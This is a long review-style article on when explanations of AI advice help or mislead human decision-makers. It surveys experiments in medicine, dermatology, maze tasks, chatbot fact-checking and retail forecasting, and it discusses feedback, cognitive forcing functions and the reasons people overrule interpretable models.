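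An error of a factor of 100 in every figure would not change the ranking of the policies, but a second mistake does. The competence policy's gain of 4.7 points is an average over only the half of doctors who would still get explanations. The other half would gain nothing, so the average over all doctors is about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from explaining everything. Likewise, the confidence policy's gain of 4.4 points applies to only 52% of cases, so its overall average is about 2.3 points.

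Khanna and colleagues also say that explaining every recommendation achieves just 52% of the gain from a perfect policy, which would explain only the correct ones. They put the perfect policy's gain at 6.3 points, but that gain would arise only in the 73% of cases where the AI is right. The overall gain would therefore be 4.6 points, and explaining every recommendation achieves 71% of that.

On the paper's own data, explaining every recommendation therefore works better than either selective policy. Withholding explanations helps only when a group does worse with them overall. The only group this might apply to is the accurate but unsure students, whose net loss was 0.7 points with a wide margin of error. These corrections don't change the finding that explanations make bad advice more persuasive, but they do undermine the case for withholding explanations.

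### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on the same task. In the study, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images. The table shows how much each format changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's answers without AI.

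| Format | Overall | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanation formats that helped most when the AI was right also hurt most when it was wrong, and the two effects grow in roughly the same proportion down the table. One would expect this if explanations made people more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it. The overall differences between formats were not statistically significant, but written explanations of wrong predictions did significantly more damage than the predictions alone.

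A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V then generated reasons for whatever the classifier had predicted. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, and this mole may well have looked a little lopsided. Xu and colleagues found that the features cited in the explanations were rarely made up. More often they were genuine warning signs that were only partly present or hard to make out, which a person without training cannot easily distinguish from clear ones.

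Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and their ratings give some indirect evidence on the assumption that Khanna and colleagues left untested. When the AI was right, written explanations improved lay people's accuracy more than heatmaps or similar images did, and this advantage was clearest among explanations that the dermatologists considered poor. Fluent writing seems to have mattered more than content. The researchers suggest that readers have to interpret a heatmap themselves, whereas a paragraph gives them a complete account. They also concede that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

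In the second part of the study, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task: naming the skin disease in each photograph from scratch. On their own, they got 11.5% right at the first attempt, and AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions barely affected their accuracy, whatever the format. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical training protected them.

The doctors' results are weak support for that conclusion, because they got only 11.5% right without help and so had little accuracy to lose. If a doctor would have named the wrong disease anyway, and a wrong prediction persuades her to name a different wrong disease, her score stays the same. The lay people started at 69.7%, so the same amount of persuasion would show clearly in their results. A better comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. The students were more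 likely than the doctors to be right only when the AI was right. The difference was modest, but it suggests that expertise helps. Jackson and colleagues also found two studies in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice.

However, expertise does not fully protect people from accepting wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects among physicians. In the skin study, it also seemed to matter whether doctors gave their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Among those given written explanations, seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. The study divided 153 doctors among eight conditions, with about 20 in each, so this result suggests a risk but does not reliably estimate its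 size.

One advantage of written explanations was that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better than when they had no AI, with a correlation of 0.494 instead of 0.084. For lay people, written explanations of wrong predictions weakened the match. Xu and colleagues think this is because doctors check the text against what they already know, while lay people use it to form their initial opinion.

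### How accurate the AI has to be

The student and skin experiments agree on the direction of the effect but not on its balance. For the students, an explanation added 6.3 points to right advice and took 4.9 from wrong advice. For the lay people, a written explanation added 4.8 points compared with the prediction alone, and took away 6.5. Explanations raise average accuracy as long as

P × gain > (1 − P) × loss

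where P is the share of the AI's recommendations that are right. If the gains and losses stayed the same for a better or worse AI, explanations would improve the students' average whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time. For the lay people the threshold would be 58%. Both AIs were well above these levels, which is why both experiments found a net gain.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a wrong answer encouraged by an explanation did twice as much harm as a right one did good, the students' threshold would rise from 44% to 61%. In skin cancer diagnosis, missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the lay people's improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles.

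The thresholds also apply only if the AI is as accurate on the job as it was in the experiment. A hospital may buy a system that has a good average record but is usually wrong about some kinds of patient, and persuasive explanations would lower accuracy for those patients.

### Feeling less responsible

Explanations might also increase reliance by changing who seems to be in charge. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. About half also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI's estimate up or down. The underlying model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

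The AI's advice was so poor that people did worse by listening to it. On average, it led participants to correct 0.6 wrong answers and abandon 1.0 right ones. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI had seemed and how responsible they held it for the outcome. Those who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible, and both of these views were associated with abandoning more right answers. But among people with similar views on competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent abandoned fewer right answers.

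Matschak and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects. Understanding the AI helps people resist its mistakes, but it also makes the AI seem like a capable colleague who shares the blame, so people check its work less carefully. Overall, the second effect was stronger, and people who found the AI more transparent abandoned more correct answers.

The idea matters for liability, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent the AI seemed, and people inclined to trust an AI may rate it highly on everything. The direct effects of the explanations were small, with correlations of 0.10 with holding the AI responsible and 0.105 with abandoning right answers. The second figure is equivalent to about 0.3 extra abandoned answers per person over the 12 cars, and in a sample of 200 either result could be due to chance. The experiment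 therefore shows that trust, a sense of shared responsibility and over-reliance are correlated, but not that explanations cause them.

The responsibility was also only a feeling. Nobody stood to lose anything by misjudging a car, and courts cannot hold an AI liable, as Matschak and colleagues point out. If professionals react the same way, an explanation could make a doctor feel less responsible for a decision without reducing her legal responsibility. Whether they do is an open question, because a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a strong reason to keep checking.

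### Explanations that people like

Explanations can make people feel better informed, or think better of the AI, without improving their decisions. In the car experiment, participants who got explanations agreed more strongly that they had plenty of explanatory information (an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 2.9 for the others), but the two groups changed their answers at similar rates. The physicians in the skin study became significantly more confident with heatmaps and with written explanations, but their accuracy rose most when they saw the prediction alone. It rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written explanations, though this difference could be due to chance. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations improved clinicians' attitudes to the AI but worsened their performance. In another, the experts who found explanations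 useful performed worse.

A hospital that chooses an AI system by asking its doctors which version they prefer may therefore end up with the most persuasive version instead of the most helpful one. Remedies such as feedback on past decisions or evidence users can check also need testing on cases where the AI is known to be wrong.

The preference may still be reasonable, since explanations have purposes other than improving accuracy. Khanna and colleagues criticize explanations but accept that they help auditors examine a system, reveal bias and give people grounds for an appeal. A patient or a rejected borrower may need the reasons for a decision even if those reasons did not improve it.

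## When explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can help someone catch an error if it looks different when the advice is wrong, or if it makes the person check something they would otherwise have trusted. The persuasive rationales in the medical-student experiment seem to have done neither. Researchers have tried five ways to do better: making answers easier to check, splitting the advice into parts, telling users afterwards whether they were right, letting mistakes show in the explanation, and making users think before they see the advice.

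### Making the answer cheaper to check

People often accept AI advice without checking it, and many researchers put this down to cognitive bias. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that it is closer to a choice about effort. A person can follow the AI with no effort, do the whole task alone, or use the explanation to check the AI's answer. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

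cost of checking < (1 − P) × value of a right decision

where P is the AI's accuracy and a check always reveals and corrects an error. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns one cent, it is worth only a fifth of a cent. An explanation can tip the balance by lowering the cost of checking, but not if checking it takes as much work as the task itself.

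Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 340 people online which of four exits connected to the start of a maze, and gave them advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, where finding a route is slow but following a line is quick, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits.

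The format of the explanation mattered too. When the same route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong exits than with the drawn route, and about as many as with no explanation. The list contained the same information, so the difference probably came from the effort of using it. In another experiment, with 114 people, raising the bonus for a right answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. People seem to check more when they have more at stake, but the stakes here were far smaller than those of a malpractice claim.

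*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general rule that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Most explanations only describe how the AI reached its answer. A loan officer who learns that the AI gave income the most weight still can't tell whether this applicant will repay. On this view, even a perfectly faithful explanation may be useless for judging a single case, although it could help an engineer debug the system.

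Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. Explanations did not clearly achieve this in any of the other 24. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were out. The five successes were also all mazes or question-answering tasks, which differ in many ways from predicting loan repayments or crimes. A checkable explanation was not enough in the small mazes, because checking also has to be easier than doing the task.

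Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, along with a chatbot's answer to each. Half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| Chatbot's response | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discernment |
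|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discernment starts below zero because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone led people to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations alone led people to follow more right answers but also more wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in wrong answers followed.

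Most people (189 of 308) never clicked a link to check the sources. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. People who clicked also took longer, averaging 2.1 minutes per question versus 1.1 for those who didn't. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and fake or inaccurate ones would presumably help less.

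*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made checking easier still by putting the evidence on the same page as the advice. In the study, 208 people assessed eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. Each person saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two evidence documents with a click. About two-thirds also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Across all participants, people relied on 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to either figure.

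The explanations did lead people to read less. Without one, 83% opened all the evidence, but only 55% to 57% did with one, so many people seem to have treated the explanation as a substitute for it. This did no measurable harm here. However, everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. Also, the alternative to using the AI's verdict was "do more research", which a cautious person could choose without having spotted an error.

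Experts may get more out of explanations that point to evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams. Teams answered each bonus question, saw answers and explanations from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, an AI agreed with the players' answer at 95% confidence while the other disagreed at 80%. The players switched to the less confident AI's answer, which was correct, because its explanation quoted the question.

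This result is only a correlation, since the AIs that cited clues may also have been better at answering. Players were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations, so a quotation could lead them to accept a wrong answer. The best signs of a right answer were coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question. When teams revised an answer, an observer attributed 54.8% of the decisions to agreement between the AIs and only 4.4% to an explanation.

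An AI's explanation may let a doctor verify a fact without verifying the conclusion. If an AI cites ST-segment elevation as its reason for diagnosing a heart attack, the doctor can confirm the elevation in seconds. But pericarditis can also cause ST-segment elevation, so confirming it could make a wrong diagnosis look safer than it is. To help the doctor catch the error, the explanation would have to cite evidence that distinguishes the two conditions.

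### Splitting the advice into parts

Many AI systems combine several kinds of data. A hospital system might use a scan and a patient's record but give a single recommendation, which hides any conflict between them. If a doctor could see that the scan suggested cancer and the record did not, she would seem to have good reason to look again.

Mishra and colleagues tested this idea in their used-car experiment. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, judged whether each car's asking price was reasonable, once from photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. All participants saw the verdict based on both, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half also saw the other two verdicts, and half of each group got written explanations.

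| What was added | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Partial verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Partial verdicts that agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Partial verdicts that disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Explanations led people to follow more correct advice, with no significant change in how many errors they caught. Partial verdicts also led people to follow more correct advice, but they caught fewer errors. The whole effect of the partial verdicts came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, people behaved much as if they hadn't seen them.

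The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its partial verdicts agreed. It was therefore a mistake to take agreement as reassurance, but not to ignore disagreement. In a real system, disagreement might well predict errors, and the experiment can't show whether people would learn to use it. The partial verdicts also came from the same model, so they were less independent than a second opinion would be.

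Agreement with an AI misled the quiz teams as well. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of its AIs gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing partial verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability. Both ideas are sensible, but no evidence supports either yet.

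### Telling users whether they were right

People might learn to use explanations better if they found out afterwards which advice was right. A loan officer might notice, for example, that the AI's reasons for refusing self-employed applicants sound convincing but often turn out to be wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on feedback. Participants first answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 95% of people to change their answer if it had been right about the first four, and 61% if it had been wrong about all four. In the second experiment, participants got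 no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

People felt unsure about those questions. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned whether each student got feedback and whether the AI held a conversation or gave only a one-line hint naming an answer. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

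| Format | AI right on earlier questions | AI wrong on earlier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students trusted an AI that had been wrong four times in a row about as much as one that had always been right. The difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance. With feedback, they became much more sceptical of the inaccurate AI.

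But feedback also raised the share of students who were misled when the good AI made a mistake, from 38% to 67%. They had learned how far to trust the AI in general but not how to recognise a bad argument, so their trust was calibrated but their reliance was not. Such trust would protect a hospital from a useless system, but could leave doctors more exposed to the rare errors of an excellent one.

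Feedback also didn't clearly work better when the AI gave reasons. Feedback had a similar effect with one-line hints, and overall the conversations misled far more students (42%) than the hints did (17%).

The same experiment also had a more encouraging result. Students had answered the earlier questions confidently too, and on these an AI that disagreed with them in conversation persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, even without feedback. One-line hints showed no such difference. Discussion may therefore help people separate good arguments from bad ones if they already know something about the subject. In the first two experiments, where people were unsure of their answers, the AI was no more persuasive on the fifth question when it argued for the truth. The result for the earlier questions is tentative because Jones and colleagues had not planned to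 compare right and wrong advice on them. They had also instructed the AI to defend false answers, some of which were hard to defend coherently, so ordinary mistakes might be harder to spot.

Broader but weaker evidence comes from *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which reanalyzed 74 studies. It compared people working with AI to the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no real gain. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

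The researchers conclude that explanations are useful only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. Their data can't establish that, because only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback and none assigned it at random. The original review of these studies found that people and AI did better together when the people were the more accurate of the two. If the studies with feedback happened to use weaker AIs, that alone could explain much of the difference.

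Prompt feedback is also rare in the jobs where errors matter most. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A doctor whose patient dies of sepsis can't tell from the death whether another dose would have saved them. Such lenders and doctors are more like the students who got no feedback than those who did.

### Letting errors show in the explanation

Sometimes an explanation contains evidence that the answer is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one wrong chatbot answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Anyone who compared the numbers could see the error.

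Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore seem mainly to have cancelled the explanations' persuasive effect.

The contradictions also arose by accident and in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways that made people more doubtful. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct, which could make contradictions more likely than in normal use. The explanations were also paragraphs of under 180 words that required no special knowledge. A contradiction in a long medical summary would be much easier to miss.

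Software could look for contradictions and highlight them, as Kim and colleagues suggest. The maze experiments suggest how well a good warning might work. In one version, the rest of the AI's route turned blue if it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. But the researchers knew where each error was, while a warning system for real advice would have to find the errors first. It also couldn't help when a wrong explanation is consistent, as most of the wrong ones in the chatbot experiment were.

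### Making users think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In an AI system, users might have to give their own answer first, wait before seeing the explanation, or consider why the advice could be wrong. These steps work by preventing users from accepting the advice with no effort, not by making the advice easier to check.

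The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, it found that forcing functions made people follow both wrong and right advice less often. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a general reluctance to follow advice rather than better judgement. People also performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* likewise reports that people often found the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. If a hospital let its doctors choose which version to use, they would probably avoid the most effective ones.

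The added time depends on the method. A short wait adds seconds, but answering before seeing the AI's advice means doing the whole task, which removes much of the time saved by using AI. That could be a serious objection for a radiologist with a long list of scans, although reading each scan first may also offer some legal protection.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice can give people something to compare it with. In the skin study described earlier, doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own were more likely to be right only when the AI was right. The quiz teams, who always answered first, switched from a right answer to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. But no team saw the AI's answer first, so the teams' expertise might explain this just as well.

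Other evidence suggests that answering first offers limited protection. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues all gave an answer and stated their confidence before the AI argued with them, and many still gave up answers they had been almost certain of. Answering first can also entrench a mistake. This may have happened to the quiz teams that rejected a correct AI answer when the other AI made the same mistake they had.

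### Which conditions have the best evidence

The strongest evidence is for explanations that make the AI's answers easier to check. They helped people catch errors in randomised experiments on two quite different tasks, mazes and factual questions, and the cost-benefit account explains why they failed to help in small mazes. The main doubt is whether they also help with professional decisions, many of which have no answer that anyone can look up.

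Feedback ranks second because it taught people which assistants to trust, not which arguments to believe. The experiments were large and randomised, and the researchers replicated the result.

Making users think first is third. It reduces over-reliance, but some of the reduction comes from following less advice of every kind.

Visible errors rank fourth because the only evidence is three accidental contradictions and results from 15 people who solved mazes. The idea is plausible, and an experiment that planted contradictions at random could quickly raise its ranking.

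Splitting the advice into partial verdicts comes last. The experiment was good, but people caught fewer errors with partial verdicts than without them. A designer who wants to show them should first check whether disagreement between the verdicts predicts mistakes and, if it does, tell users.

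## Why people overrule models they can understand

People sometimes accept less of an AI's advice after seeing how it works, even where nobody could sue. They may think they can improve on a method they understand, or lose respect for it once they see how simple it is. Researchers have to rule out these more ordinary causes before concluding that people are rejecting advice to protect themselves.

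### The retail experiment

At Tapestry, the American company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that advised them. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the allocators got advice for half their decisions from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the rest, they got it from a machine-learning model they could not follow, which used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

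The allocators accepted more advice from the model they could not understand, and performed better with it. Where the two models were about equally good, overruling the simple one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and less revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them decision-makers, and concluded that the difference arose from a combination of "overconfident troubleshooting" of the simple algorithm and the role the allocators' own colleagues had played in developing the machine-learning model. Overconfident troubleshooting means overruling a method because one thinks one understands it better than one does. Suppose a store sold 10, 12 and 20 bags in the last three weeks, and the simple algorithm recommends sending 16. The allocator can see that the 20 raised the recommendation, decides that a holiday weekend caused it, and sends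 12. That explanation may be right, but such explanations are easy to invent, and the interviews suggest that allocators often did so. They could not pick apart the machine-learning model's recommendations in the same way because they could not see the calculation.

The experiment can't show that readability alone made the difference. Allocators who could not examine the machine-learning model themselves were reassured to know that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. The company was also replacing the simple algorithm with the machine-learning model at the time, which employees could have taken as a sign that the new model was better. Although a lawsuit was unlikely, allocators presumably cared what their managers thought.

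A laboratory experiment avoids most of these problems by keeping the algorithm the same and changing only what people learn about it. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, asked people online to run an imaginary bread shop. In each of 30 rounds, they chose how many loaves to order, saw the AI's recommendation, and either kept their own number or took the AI's. People who received only general information about the AI took its number 45.2% of the time. The figure was 46.5% for those who learned why the AI was designed as it was, 39.9% for those who saw step by step how it calculated an order, and 35.7% for those who got both explanations. The drop with the step-by-step explanation alone could be due to chance, but the drop with both probably was not.

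Most of this overruling was a mistake, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI would have. Participants' comments suggested that once they could reproduce the AI's calculation, they thought they could beat it. Altintas and colleagues call this computational overconfidence and believe it is strongest when demand is steady. But people also had less reason to follow the AI's advice then, because following it every time would have raised profits by only about 3%, compared with 27% when demand was volatile.

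These results seem to conflict with the medical-student experiment, in which explanations made people follow more advice. The difference may be due to the kind of explanation. GPT-4o gave reasons to choose a particular drug, while a step-by-step calculation only shows how the model reached its answer, and readers can disagree with any step.

### Advice that looks too simple

People may also reject a readable model because it disappoints them. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann et al., 2021) reports a test of this with 509 people online, and the same team later published a set of such experiments in a journal (Lehmann, Haubitz et al., 2022). Participants saw a product's sales for ten periods, forecast the next period, received an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. The algorithm's forecast was the same for everyone, but one group learned nothing about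 its source, another learned that it was the average of the ten periods, and a third saw how a neural network had calculated it.

| What people saw | Weight of advice | Understanding (out of 7) | Average error (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 49.3% | 3.7 | 111 |
| Simple average | 36.5% | 6.4 | 135 |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 4.6 | 107 |

If someone first forecast 1,200 units and the algorithm forecast 1,000, these weights would produce final forecasts of about 1,101, 1,127 and 1,089. People relied least on the method they understood best, and their errors were 21% larger than those of people who knew nothing about the method. The algorithm's average error was 66 units, so every group would have been more accurate if it had copied the algorithm's forecasts.

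Among people who saw a method, those who considered it too simple for the task gave its advice much less weight, while those who considered it too complex did not. But they rated the method after making their forecasts, so some may have justified ignoring it by calling it too simple.

The simple average was the best possible forecast because the researchers had generated sales with no trend or seasonal pattern. Real sales have both, so a manager who distrusts a simple average will often be right. The experiment therefore shows that people discount simple methods, but not that they are usually wrong to do so.

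It also suggests another explanation for the retail experiment, where the unpopular algorithm was an average too. The allocators may have thought the algorithm was crude and never believed they could fix it. The two explanations imply different behavior. Someone disappointed in the algorithm should discount all of its advice, while an overconfident troubleshooter should overrule it mainly when a particular number looks odd and they can think of a reason why.

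### Reading the formula and missing the error

Being able to read a model can stop people from overruling it when they should. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model's formula used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some people saw the formula and others saw only the predictions, which were the same for everyone.

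On ordinary apartments, people followed a visible two-feature price formula no more closely than a hidden eight-feature one. For an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two-feature formula's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not include the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screens.

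The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. But the experiment also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who saw the formula estimated its sale price less accurately as well.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the formula to notice that the apartment was unusual. In the last experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another version, people estimated all the prices before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Both results support the suspicion and fit the rule that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check. The formula let people check the arithmetic, but the mistake came from something the formula left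 out.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are more willing to use a model at all when they can see how it works. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals and showed about half of them charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's forecast. Separately, the researchers let some people change the forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, which made them clearly more willing to use the model. People who saw the charts were only slightly more willing, and that difference could be due to chance.

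The charts did not put people off, contrary to what the retail experiment might suggest. But people decided only once whether to use the model, before seeing any of its forecasts, so they had no surprising number to troubleshoot. The experiment is therefore a weak test of overconfidence. It does suggest that some people reject a model because they dislike giving up control, whatever they think of its method. Having control sometimes helped, since 68 people beat the model, though some no doubt got lucky. Of those 68, 67 had seen the model's forecasts.

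### When advice is surprising

An AI could help people most with surprising advice, because they would not have thought of it themselves, but this is also the advice they are most inclined to reject. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri studied a computer game in which players run a kitchen and assign chopping, cooking and plating to virtual workers. After two rounds the chef, who is the fastest worker, leaves. Some players then got a tip from an algorithm to have the server cook two of the four burgers. This is the best strategy, presumably because burgers would otherwise queue for the sous-chef, but it sounds wrong because the server cooks slowly. Other players got a tip from earlier players to have the server cook only once.

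Depending on the round, 24% to 48% of players followed the algorithm's tip, while 83% to 88% followed the human tip. Yet 19% of those who received the algorithm's tip reached the best possible result in the final round, compared with fewer than 1% of everyone else.

The players' comments show several ways they came to reject the tip. One player noticed that the server took 12 units of time to cook a burger and the sous-chef only eight, and concluded that the tip made no sense. Another tried it once, finished in 41 units, went back to the old method and finished in 38 every time after that. The best possible time was 34, but reaching it meant reorganising the other workers too. A third ignored the tip for two rounds, ran into trouble, tried it and finished in 34 twice in a row. Players who gave up after one bad round resemble some people in research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why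 Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust*, who distrusted an AI after a single failure.

The third player's experience matches the findings of *Sensemaking and AI* (di Prisco and Dello Russo, 2026), which studied when people investigate unexpected suggestions. In its experiments, people whose own approach to a task had unexpectedly failed were more likely to try to work out the AI's reasoning, but also more likely to accept its suggestion blindly. Recordings of people thinking aloud suggest that this happens because, after a failure, they stopped working on the original problem and looked for reasons why the AI might be right, ignoring other clues. The last experiment found signs that this harms performance when the AI is wrong. A person can therefore put a lot of effort into investigating a mistaken suggestion and end up justifying it instead of checking it.

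By analogy, even without fear of a lawsuit, a doctor may dismiss an unusual recommendation without much thought when her treatment is working, or talk herself into accepting it when her patient is getting worse.

Offering an explanation may do little to change this. *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence* reports an online-rental experiment in which people followed a recommendation less when it looked like an abnormal loss than when it looked like a gain. The effect was weaker when the adviser was an AI, and seeking an explanation made little difference.

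People sometimes reject advice because there is too much of it. IESE, a business school, reports that most managers at the fashion chain Zara were more likely to depart from a pricing system's recommendations when there were too many to check.

### Telling the kinds of override apart

In a log of decisions, a justified override, an overconfident one and a defensive one look the same. Separating them takes other evidence.

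| Kind of override | What the person privately believes | If accountability increases | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | The advice is wrong, and it is | Should change little | Where the AI makes mistakes |
| Overconfident | The advice is wrong, but it is right | May fall if the person checks more | Where the method is easy to second-guess |
| Defensive | The advice is right | Rises if rejecting is the safer choice | Where someone is likely to review the decision |

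The most direct way to test for defensive rejection is to find out what the decision-maker privately believes. A doctor's note in the patient's record will not reveal this, because she knows a lawyer may read it. Researchers would have to ask her anonymously, and preferably before the decision, which choice is best for the patient. Asking whether the AI is probably right is not enough, because a doctor who thinks a high dose is 80% likely to be right may honestly refuse it if being wrong would kill the patient. People may also reject advice on moral grounds even when they believe it is accurate. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), some participants did so when explanations revealed bias against women and non-white borrowers.

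People who overrule a model sincerely think its advice is wrong, whether they are justified or overconfident, so telling the two apart requires results from many decisions. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues collected such results in retail pricing, using field experiments that blocked some of the price changes managers proposed and let others through. If products earn more when managers' changes go through than when they are blocked, the overrides add value. A hospital could hardly block doctors' overrides at random, but it could test those overrides on simulated patients with known diagnoses.

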